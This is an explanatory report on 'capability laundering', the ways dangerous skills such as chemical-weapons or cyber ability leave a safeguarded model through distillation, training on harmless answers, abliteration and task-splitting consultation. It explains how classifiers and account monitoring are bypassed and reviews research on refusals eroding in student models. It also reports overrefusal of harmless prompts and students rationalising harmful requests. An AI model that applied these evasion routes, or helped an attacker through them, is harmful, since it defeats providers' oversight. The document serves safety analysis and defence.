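# Capability laundering: how dangerous AI capabilities pass into other models without their safeguards

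## What capability laundering means

Capability laundering is the transfer of a safeguarded AI model's capabilities to another system that lacks the safeguards, through steps that can each look harmless. A safeguard here is anything that keeps people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or checking who holds an account.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) built a working example in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They chose eight tasks related to chemical weapons, the sort of request that Anthropic designs its safeguards to block. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the chemistry of harmless substances instead, and it answered because the questions gave it no reason to refuse. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on the answers. After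 training, Llama did better on the weapons tasks with no further help from Claude, closing roughly 40% of the gap between its original performance and that of an unrestricted Claude.

*Divide, Consult, Conquer*, a Microsoft paper by Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), introduced the term "capability laundering" in September 2026 for one specific method, though the practice is older than the name. The attacker gives the harmful task to a small model that runs on their own computer and has had its refusals removed. When the small model gets stuck, it sends a fragment of the problem, such as a calculation or a short routine, to a stronger, safeguarded model without revealing the purpose. It then checks the reply, adds it to its work and continues. The method requires no training. In the paper's cybersecurity tests, this help allowed the best small model to solve between a third and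 just over three quarters of the tasks it had failed alone, depending on the task set.

The name can also cover the chemistry case, where the help arrives through training instead of live conversation. In this broad sense, capability laundering is any movement of a capability from a safeguarded model into a system without those safeguards, through steps that each look permissible. This sense extends Microsoft's usage and is not established. Among those who study the training routes, Kaunismaa and colleagues write of "elicitation attacks", and AI companies mostly of "adversarial distillation". A conversation and a training run leave different traces and call for different defences, but this report groups them because a provider who inspects one exchange at a time will find nothing wrong in either case, since the harmful result is assembled elsewhere.

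### Weights, training and copies

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that runs them. Training sets the weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), divides training into two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous datasets, including much of the public internet, and picks up a broad range of facts and patterns. In post-training, the developer refines the model by having it imitate good solutions or by rewarding it for solving hard problems. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it in post-training, when they also teach a model to refuse, and anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model further.

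The order matters a good deal. By the time a developer teaches a model to turn down a question, the model may already have learned the answer, and refusal training mostly changes what it does with that answer. (Post-training adds real skill too, so it would be wrong to think of it as only a lesson in manners.)

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. As CNAS points out, a developer can control which skills the student learns through the choice and number of prompts. The company that owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. An outsider usually has only the text of the answers, which carries less information but is still enough to train a student.

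Whether an outsider needs to launder a model's capabilities depends on how the developer released it. With a closed model, users send text to the provider's servers and get text back. With an open-weight model, they download the weights and run them themselves. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, a commentary on biosecurity, lists three safety advantages of closed models: the company can see what people ask, it can add guardrails, and users cannot retrain the model to remove them. Open-weight models generally lack all three by default. They are also not far behind in capability. The Counterfactual puts the average lag at roughly three months, while the November update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) says only that it was under a year. Someone who wants to transfer capabilities from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can therefore start with an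 open-weight model that is already strong.

### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

Providers stack their safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. The International AI Safety Report describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing that model family, describes several layers of safeguards. The innermost layer is refusal training. The next consists of classifiers, which are programs that separate permitted content from suspect content. One type, used on the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text and a separate check determines whether to block it. Another classifier identifies conversations that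 touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which checks the response against a list of threats. The outermost layer applies to accounts. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban an account that repeatedly tests the limits, and it lets vetted researchers apply for looser limits. The company also trains refusals separately from the classifiers, so that both are less likely to miss the same thing.

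Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that is in the weights. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products "sharing identical model weights". Fable is for the general public and has additional safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. The products differ in the software around the weights and in who may use them. Anthropic described the classifiers of the earlier Fable 5 as "separate AI systems", in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. When the classifiers detect a request that concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or that looks like distillation, a different model answers in Fable's place.

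So the outer layers cannot carry over to a copy. A student model trained on a safeguarded model's answers learns from text that the classifiers have already let through, not from the classifiers themselves. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity are also separate programs. OpenAI has to train and tune them afresh for each model because the patterns of activity differ, so anyone who wanted to use one with a copy would have to rebuild it. Open-weight developers sometimes ship a content filter with their models, as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter off.

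A student model could in principle learn to refuse if it saw enough refusals, but somebody collecting answers to build up a skill has little reason to keep them. A harmless parallel appeared in July 2026. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model that the company CTGT trained on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence for them, while the student answered that there was. CTGT had expected some of the censorship to carry over. This is a company's own research on its own student, and political censorship differs from a refusal to help with weapons, but the result does show that a trained-in restriction can fail to transfer when other abilities do.

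### Jailbreaks, theft and authorised distillation

OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to get round refusal training and draw out harmful help. A successful jailbreak produces an answer that the model should not have given, so OpenAI can reproduce the failure, fix the gap and test again. Laundering may produce no such answer. Russinovich and colleagues argue that a provider's filters can classify every exchange correctly while the combined system stays unsafe. They add that blocking every formula or routine that might contribute to misuse would shut out many engineers and scientists. They want developers to test for laundering separately, because a model can pass a jailbreak test and still be open to laundering.

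In practice, the line between this and jailbreaking is blurry. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes people writing prompts to extract a model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it produces before its answer, which providers usually hide. The method is close to a jailbreak, but the aim is to collect training data, and the subject may be harmless, such as algebra.

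Weight theft is easier to distinguish from capability laundering. A thief who copies the weights file has an exact copy of the entire model. Companies guard against this with access controls, hardened infrastructure and programmes to catch insiders. CNAS observes that distillation bypasses all of these defences because it never touches the file. It uses the model's answers, which a provider cannot lock away because customers pay for them, and produces only a partial copy.

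Distillation with permission is ordinary engineering. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions that it released openly, and OpenAI sells customers tools to distil its models. Adversarial distillation is the same technique used without the owner's permission, usually against the terms of use. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term in roughly that way. CNAS defines it much more narrowly, as extraction at scale, through unauthorised access to American systems, for the benefit of a foreign adversary.

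Both of those definitions depend on who is copying the model and whether they have permission. Capability laundering depends on whether the new model has safeguards as well as the capability. A company with every right to distil a model might release a student with no refusals, and a rival that distils without permission might add good ones of its own. An owner can rebuild the safeguards more easily because it has the original training data and classifiers, but permission to distil doesn't guarantee that it will.

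### Capability, willingness and visibility

When people call one model safer than another, they may mean that it cannot do something harmful, that it will refuse when asked, or that somebody would notice if it did. A model can easily have one of these properties without the others, and laundering passes on a dangerous capability without the safeguards that accompanied it.

Developers already measure capability and willingness separately. They test what a model can do using a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign on its own, and that the fully trained model refused such tasks. If someone removed the refusals, only the helpful-only result would still be reassuring. Governments do not always measure both. CTC Sentinel (2026), the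 journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, also distinguishes between having dangerous knowledge and responding to a request for it. It notes that American agreements with the major laboratories cover cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, but that there appear to be no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to a user who wants help with a terrorist act.

Researchers at FAR.AI, in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs*, fold capability and willingness into one figure:

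effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge × share of harmful requests the model complies with

A hypothetical model that gets 70% of the test right and complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 0.035 (0.70 × 0.05). If its refusals are removed so that it complies with 95%, it scores 0.665, nineteen times as much, though it has learned nothing new. The product is a rough measure, because a model that knows the answers to test questions may still be unable to carry out a plan, but it shows why a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

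That figure doesn't account for visibility, which is a large part of the case for hosted models. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer than about persistent probing. It reasons that an attacker would probably need tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would wear them down. That seems right for a model on OpenAI's servers, but not for one on the attacker's own machine, where nobody can ban them and they can try as often as they like. A distilled student may therefore be less capable than its teacher, and safer in that respect, but also far more willing to help and completely unobserved.

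A transfer can mislead the provider, which sees only permitted requests. The provider can link queries from one account and monitor the tools it hosts, but Russinovich and colleagues point out that it generally cannot observe a model on someone else's computer or the pieces being combined there.

A reassuring report based on a model's refusals could be fair for a closed model with its safeguards in place, but for an open-weight model it misses the main danger, which is what happens once somebody modifies the model. UK AISI points out that tests that look only at inputs and outputs cannot assess this. Auditors with full access can modify the model themselves and better estimate the worst case.

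Finally, the regulator sees only a small model, as New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, shows. The original version, as DLA Piper (2025) summarised it, counted a model as "frontier" if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million of compute, or if the developer had distilled it from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. California's equivalent law had no distillation clause, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York has since amended its definition to match, removing the clause. The remaining test measures the effort that went into training a particular model, but a student also benefits from effort that somebody else paid for. Even the old clause would have missed fine-tuning on a few thousand answers, which is all that most of the chemistry experiments used, because it costs far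 less than $5 million.

### The four routes

A capability can leave its safeguards behind in four main ways.

| Route | Access needed | Is training involved? | What moves | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The teacher's answers, in quantity | Yes | The skills that the prompts ask for, such as coding or reasoning | Classifiers and account checks; most or all of the refusals; some of the teacher's ability |
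| Training on harmless answers | Permitted answers in a field next to the dangerous one, and an open-weight model | Yes | General skill in the field, which carries over to tasks the teacher refuses | The same safeguards, and a larger share of the ability on the dangerous task |
| Removing refusals | The weights of an open-weight model | Usually, though direct editing of the weights also works | The whole model, with nearly everything it can do | Refusal training, and any filter that came with the download |
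| Consultation | An account with a safeguarded model, and an unrestricted model to run locally | No | Answers to separate pieces of one task | All the safeguards, which go on working, and every ability nobody asked about |

Training a student model on harmless answers works the same way as ordinary distillation. But ordinary distillation improves the student at the tasks in its training data, while the chemistry experiment improved it at something deliberately excluded from that data. This result is more surprising, and harder for a provider to guard against.

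Removing refusals fits the definition a little awkwardly, since the capability loses its safeguard but stays in the same weights rather than passing to another model. It belongs in the table because the other routes often depend on it. Kaunismaa and colleagues started from "abliterated" models, whose weights somebody had already altered so that they would never refuse, and all four small models in the Microsoft paper were abliterated too.

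The routes also differ in how long a provider can control the result. With consultation, the help stops when the provider closes the attacker's account, at least until the attacker opens another. After a training run, the trained model keeps the capability even if the provider closes the account.

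## How distillation copies a capability without its safeguards

To distil a model, a developer chooses a set of prompts, collects the teacher's replies, discards the poor ones and trains the student on the rest. The student usually refuses few requests because the training data contain few refusals, and training on such data does not teach it to refuse.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, describe an ordinary case of distillation. They had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answer about 20,000 mathematics problems several times each, writing out its reasoning before the answer. They used a program to check the final answers, kept only the correct replies, and trained smaller models on them. Before training, a student model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) solved 14.7%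 of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. Afterward it solved 66.0%.

A filter like this determines the quality of the training data. It is easy to build in mathematics because answers are either right or wrong. In fields without an answer key, a person or another model has to check the answers.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale, using about 800,000 samples to train a series of smaller models to reason like R1, DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model. They also report that some of the web pages they used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so their base model may have indirectly picked up knowledge from those models through unplanned distillation.

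### Soft labels and plain text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to compress large models, or groups of models, into one small enough to serve many users cheaply. They owned both teacher and student, so they could use everything the teacher computed. Their main observation was that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. A network that reads handwritten digits may be almost certain that an image shows a 2, but the tiny probabilities it gives to 3 and 7 indicate which of those the image resembles more.

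The network computes a score zᵢ for each possible answer, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose that the scores for 2, 3 and 7 are 5, 2 and 0, and ignore the other digits. At T = 1 the probabilities come to 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, and a student that copied them would learn little beyond the fact that the image shows a 2. At T = 5 they come to 52%, 29% and 19%, so the resemblance to a 3 counts for far more. Hinton and colleagues trained the student on these softened probabilities, or soft labels, with a loss (the number that training tries to make as small as possible) of this form:

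loss = T² × CE(teacher at T, student at T) + w × CE(correct label, student at T = 1)

CE stands for cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is large when the student gives low probability to outcomes the target rates as likely. The factor T² offsets the effect of raising the temperature, which shrinks the soft labels' influence on the weights by roughly that amount. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a fairly small w, so the student learned mostly from the teacher rather than from the correct labels. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation, compared with 67 for the large teacher.

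An outsider generally has only the text of the replies. The usual loss for training on text is:

loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), averaged over the examples

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the reply (a token is a word or part of one), and q is the probability the student assigns to that token given everything before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely.

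A single reply looks like a much cruder target than a full set of probabilities, but on average the target is the same. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the teacher gives reply y to prompt x, and q(y|x) for the student's. Averaged over all the replies the teacher might give, the loss on one prompt is:

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x) + Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The sum −Σ p log p is the teacher's entropy, which measures how varied its replies are. Nothing the student learns can change it. The sum containing p/q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. It is zero when the student gives every reply exactly the probability that the teacher gives it, and positive otherwise. Over the whole dataset, then:

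average loss = average over the chosen prompts of [entropy of teacher + KL(teacher ‖ student)]

So training on sampled text pulls the student towards the teacher's full range of replies, as soft labels at T = 1 would. It is less efficient, because the outsider needs many replies to learn what one set of probabilities would have shown.

### How refusals drop out

That average covers only the prompts the developer chose. If the teacher wouldn't refuse any of them, the loss is the same whether or not the student refuses harmful requests.

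In an invented example, a teacher answers a harmless coding question with one of two correct solutions, giving the first 70% of the time and the second 30%. Before training, the student gives the first solution 30% of the time and the second 60%, and refuses the remaining 10%. Its loss is 0.996 (using natural logarithms), of which 0.611 is the teacher's entropy and 0.385 is the KL divergence. Perfect training reduces the KL divergence to zero, leaving a loss of 0.611.

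Suppose two students, A and B, have both learned to match the teacher on coding questions. The teacher refuses 99% of harmful requests, student A refuses 95%, and student B refuses 5%.

| | Refuses harmful requests | Loss on coding questions only | Loss when one prompt in ten is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 95% | 0.611 | 0.558 |
| Student B | 5% | 0.611 | 0.846 |

With coding questions alone, training cannot tell A from B. If harmful requests make up a tenth of the prompts and the teacher's refusals stay in the data, B's loss is about half as high again as A's, and training would push B towards refusing. (A's loss falls slightly because a teacher that nearly always refuses is easy to predict.)

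Filtering can make the student refuse less often than the teacher. Suppose the teacher answers a borderline request four times in ten, and the developer deletes the six refusals as useless. The remaining data contain only answers, so the student learns to answer that request every time. If the teacher always refuses, the request disappears from the training data. A filter for useful replies therefore also removes refusals, even if its developer was thinking only about quality. The correctness check that Ren and colleagues used would have deleted any refusal, since a refusal contains no correct answer.

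The argument covers only what the loss constrains, and training can change other behavior too. The same weights produce the student's replies to every prompt, so training it to code better can also change how it responds to a request for help making a weapon. The loss does not determine whether the student becomes more or less likely to refuse, and developers can find out only by testing it.

Hinton and colleagues showed that a student can learn to recognize a digit missing from its training examples. They removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student at first misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because it had learned that threes almost never occur. After the researchers corrected for this, it misread only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to 3 when classifying other digits. A student trained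 on a teacher's full probabilities might in principle learn something about refusing in the same way. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) discusses a related effect called subliminal learning, in which traits can pass to a student through text unrelated to them.

### What richer signals add

The Frontier Model Forum sorts methods of adversarial distillation by what they extract from the teacher. The simplest methods collect pairs of prompts and replies. Some also collect reasoning traces, which show the steps between prompt and reply. Others have the teacher criticise and improve reasoning from another source, or grade an answer and explain the grade, which exposes the standards it applies. In another method, a separate program learns to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's, and the student trains until the program no longer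 can. The Forum stresses that all these methods have innocent uses, which makes them hard to police.

It also lists the skills people try to extract: mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, interpreting images and diagrams, and general problem-solving. Records of tool use matter for coding because they show the whole task, including which commands the teacher ran, what came back and what it tried next, most of which a final answer would leave out.

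When the teacher supplies grades instead of text, the student writes its own attempts, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. The student can therefore learn from the teacher's judgement without copying its wording. The limit on coverage still applies, because grades for mathematics contain no information about which requests to refuse.

Ren and colleagues measured how much reasoning traces help by training student models on the same problems and written solutions, with and without the reasoning that preceded each solution. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 66.0% on AIME when trained with the reasoning and 17.0% without it, barely above its score before training. The traces also helped in subjects the training data did not cover. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the student rose from 44.1% to 63.3% with traces, but only to 48.3% without them.

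Much of this seems to come from the habits in the traces rather than the mathematics. The researchers also trained the student on traces from a simple number game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game involves almost no mathematical knowledge, but its traces are full of trying something, checking it and backing up. The student's AIME score rose to 41.7%, well above its score after training on solved mathematics problems without reasoning.

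A student model needs some ability of its own to benefit. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little from the same traces and got worse on some tests. After one pass through the data, the 14-billion-parameter student had improved at mathematics but had gained little or got worse in other areas. It improved more broadly only with further training, so someone who tests a student early could easily conclude that little has transferred.

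OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports an internal study of the same question in cybersecurity. OpenAI started every student from the same pretrained model and trained it on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. Some students had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces, while others saw what a customer normally sees: final replies, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's interactions with tools. OpenAI compared the students on cybersecurity benchmarks after this supervised training and again after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score.

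After the supervised stage, the student trained on exact traces usually did better than the one trained on visible material. After reinforcement learning, it kept its lead only at the largest tested inference budget (the amount of computation a model may spend on a task), according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). At smaller budgets, the student trained on visible material did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports less precisely that the advantage persisted at higher budgets.

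OpenAI nevertheless takes the results to suggest that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive skill. That seems reasonable for attackers able to do long runs, who may be the ones who matter most. But the study measures only how much the hidden reasoning adds beyond what the visible material already transfers. Even if a provider hid the reasoning perfectly, the visible material it sells would still be useful for training. It is less clear why the exact traces lost their advantage at smaller budgets. They may teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if the budget lets it finish.

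### Safety the student never received

A distilled model that complies with a harmful request may have lost a safeguard or never had one, depending on the model it was built from. Guo and colleagues built most of their distilled R1 models from base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, so there were few safeguards for distillation to remove.

R1, the teacher model, also had limited safety to pass on. Guo and colleagues rate its safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior only when R1 runs with DeepSeek's risk control system, which no student model could inherit. The Frontier Model Forum expects a similar outcome in coding, with distilled models keeping strong skills but learning little or none of the source model's safety training.

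*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open-weight models from thirteen families, mainly by attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that produce an unsafe response. The distilled R1 models were among the three most vulnerable families. Among the student models that began as base models, distillation did little for the safety of Qwen2.5-14B but made the larger Qwen2.5-32B more resistant to one type of attack.

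Base models sometimes refuse requests, which makes it harder to tell whether training removed a safeguard or the model never had one. Ren and colleagues found that, even before any instruction training, their base models often refused harmful requests briefly and directly. The models may have learned this from chatbot answers on the web, like those Guo and colleagues found in their own pretraining data. So even a student that starts from a base model may have a little safety that further training could remove.

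### Safety the student had and lost

One of the distilled R1 models started from a model with refusal training, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. Li and colleagues tested it on harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, adding text to each one to nudge the model towards complying. The attack succeeded 7.9% of the time against the original Llama and 58.6% of the time against the distilled version. The rates for requests without the added text could be quite different.

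Two other problems make the exact size of the loss uncertain. Li and colleagues identify the original as Llama 3.1, but DeepSeek's table lists Llama 3.3, so they may have compared the student with the wrong model. They also count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful, which gives a model that writes out its reasoning an extra way to fail. Neither problem seems likely to account for a sevenfold increase.

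It was also the worst case. Distillation made another student, Qwen3-8B, more resistant to a stronger version of the same attack. On SorryBench, a broader set of harmful requests, the success rate fell from 16.1% to 9.0%. The success rate of an attack that inserted text at the start of the model's reply barely changed, from 36.5% to 37.3%. Li and colleagues still conclude that simple distillation of reasoning generally weakens safety, which fits most but not all of their results.

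Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. In each of three model families, they distilled a larger model into a smaller one, both with safety training, using harmless everyday instructions. Their loss gave equal weight to the KL divergence and to ordinary training on reference answers. They formatted some training examples with the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's in a chat, and left others as plain text. The table gives attack success rates on two benchmarks, with all the models tested in chat format.

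| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | After, chat format | After, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

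With chat-format examples, every student became less safe on both benchmarks, though by very different amounts. This happened even though the students had already learned to refuse, their teachers also refused, and the training data were harmless. The loss does not rule out this side effect. A likely reason the students became more compliant is that every example shows a model doing what a user asked.

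Plain-text training looks much safer in the table partly because the test used a different format from the training. When Budathoki and colleagues tested in plain text, the Gemma student trained on plain text had a SORRY-Bench rate of 41.0%, roughly double the 19.9% of the model it started from.

The researchers also examined the students' internal activity. In many models, harmful and harmless requests produce activity that differs along a particular direction, called the refusal direction. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the students' refusal direction and the original was 0.53 to 0.75 after chat-format distillation and at least 0.97 after plain-text distillation. So the chat-format students had changed internally as well as in their replies. All the students were small, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so larger models or fuller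 training could give different numbers.

Reasoning traces appear to make the problem worse. When Ren and colleagues tested their mathematics student models on harmful requests, attack success had risen substantially in all three models trained with traces, and much less in those trained on the same solutions without them. Many of the students trained on traces began with a warning, concluded that the request was probably for educational purposes and then answered it. A rule-based search found this self-justification in 67.3% of responses after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before training.

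Ren and colleagues suggest that models learn persistence from the traces. A model that has learned to keep looking for a way past an obstacle in a proof may treat its own refusal as another obstacle. The mathematics itself probably isn't the cause, since the two training sets had the same problems and final solutions. The persistence explanation is more speculative, although self-justification and attack success rose together during training.

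Safety can also improve in one respect and decline in another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. In a test of attempts to extract private information, the distilled models leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models. But in a test of moral judgement, the distilled models refused 32.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models. They also rarely declined questions about events after their training data ended. A higher refusal rate may therefore mean that a model has become worse at telling which requests to refuse.

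### When safety does transfer

If the student learns only from what is in the data, the obvious remedy is to add refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open-weight models on its replies. They then tested the students on a separate set of 3,150 prompts, some in languages absent from the training data.

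All three students became easier to jailbreak in the main run. The jailbreak success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. It rose from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, but repeated runs showed this change was not statistically significant. The teacher's rate was 3.1%. All three students also got worse at school mathematics.

Part of the problem seems to be what counted as a refusal. Using another model as a judge, Zhang and colleagues classed 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe while discussing the sensitive subject in some detail. A capable teacher can manage that balance, but a small student may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed the boundary answers, two of the students became safer than they had been before distillation, though the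 losses in mathematics remained. The researchers also suggest that the students magnified the teacher's weaknesses and forgot some of their earlier training, but the evidence for the role of boundary answers is stronger because they tested it directly.

Other attempts have gone better. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% gain in safety when a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters learned from safety data written by Qwen3-8B. But the distilled model's reasoning got worse, as happened whenever the researchers used safety data from a different model family. They prefer having a model write its own safety examples, which they find leaves its reasoning intact.

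*SafeSteer* (2026) shows that a student need not copy all of a teacher's caution. It used a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that the teacher turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The paper reports that the student became safer without refusing harmless requests too often, and that the same pattern held in all four models tested.

Another approach is to teach the student the reasoning behind a refusal as well as the refusal. In deliberative alignment, a teacher model receives a harmful or harmless prompt with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and replies. The developer filters the results for safety and removes the policy text, then trains the student on the reasoning and the reply. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teachers and six students. The students'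 safety depended on the pairing, and a larger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. Weak teachers also reduced the students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

Unsafe behaviour from before the training also survived. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had initially drawn an unsafe reply, more than half of the samples were safe. The unsafe replies tended to be those in which the student's internal activity stayed closest to that of the model it had started from, so the researchers kept the reply that least resembled the original model by this measure. On average, this cut attack success by between 28% and 35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on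 a test of general knowledge.

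## How training on harmless answers can raise harmful skill

In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, training Llama on harmless answers from Claude made it better at weapons tasks. An open-weight model with its refusals removed will attempt any request, but it often lacks the scientific knowledge to write a coherent procedure. A frontier model has that knowledge but refuses to apply it to weapons. However, much of this knowledge is ordinary laboratory chemistry, such as choosing suitable conditions and putting steps in a workable order, and a safeguarded model will explain it to anyone who asks about a harmless substance.

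The researchers tried this with four open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, usually with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher. They also screened out substances that a model rated as useful for weapons, so the result could not depend on dangerous answers the safeguards had missed. Anthropic researchers had already used the eight weapons tasks to test a system built to block them.

### Grading a procedure that nobody carries out

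Nobody carried out the procedures, for obvious reasons, so the findings depend on how well a grader can judge a procedure from its text.

The earlier Anthropic work used keyword rubrics. Researchers generate many good answers to a task, pick out the recurring technical terms, such as a temperature or a pressure, and score a new answer by how many of those terms it contains. An answer can score well even if its steps are in a physically impossible order. The rubric also gives all mistakes equal weight, although a slightly wrong temperature may only lower the yield, while a badly chosen solvent can destroy the product.

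Kaunismaa and colleagues designed a replacement called anchored comparison. They divide each task into three or four subgoals. A judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the new answer with several reference answers, called anchors, on each subgoal, and the researchers average the differences. Scores run from 0 to 8, and a 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. The anchors don't have to be correct, because they are only a fixed point of comparison.

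The researchers then checked both methods against human judgement. Chemical-weapons experts chose the more useful answer in each of 120 pairs, drawn from four of the tasks. In a separate test, another model planted realistic errors in good answers, and the researchers counted how often an error lowered the score.

| Check | Anchored comparison | Keyword rubric | Preferring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
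| Agreement with the experts' choices | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Rank correlation with how strongly the experts preferred an answer | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Planted errors that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% | not tested |

The rubric did barely better than a rule that picks the longer answer, and it was worse than that rule at tracking how strongly the experts preferred an answer.

In a further test, the researchers scored published, expert-checked procedures for making harmless substances alongside the models' own attempts. Under anchored comparison, the published procedures scored 4.6, Claude's answers 2.6 and Llama's 0.8, which is the order one would hope for. But the published procedures and Llama's answers each contained about 40% of the rubrics' keywords, while Claude's answers contained 82%. The keywords came from a strong model's answers, so the rubric scores seem to reflect writing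 like a strong model more than being right. This is a serious flaw in an experiment where the student models learn from a strong model's writing.

Anchored comparison is better, but it still missed about half the planted errors. If the misses are independent, an answer with two errors would escape any penalty about a quarter of the time. A judge that looks for differences between two answers may also overlook a mistake that both contain. That could easily happen here, because Claude wrote some of the anchors and most of the training data.

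Answer length could also distort the results, because longer answers scored higher on both measures. The researchers estimated that doubling the length of Llama's answers to one task could by itself have looked like a 44% recovery of the gap. They therefore steered all the models towards the same length and discarded answers that were far from it. They did this in every main experiment except the one on the amount of training data, which they ran early and lacked the resources to repeat.

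### Performance gap recovered

To express the gain from training, Kaunismaa and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (F − W) / (S − W)

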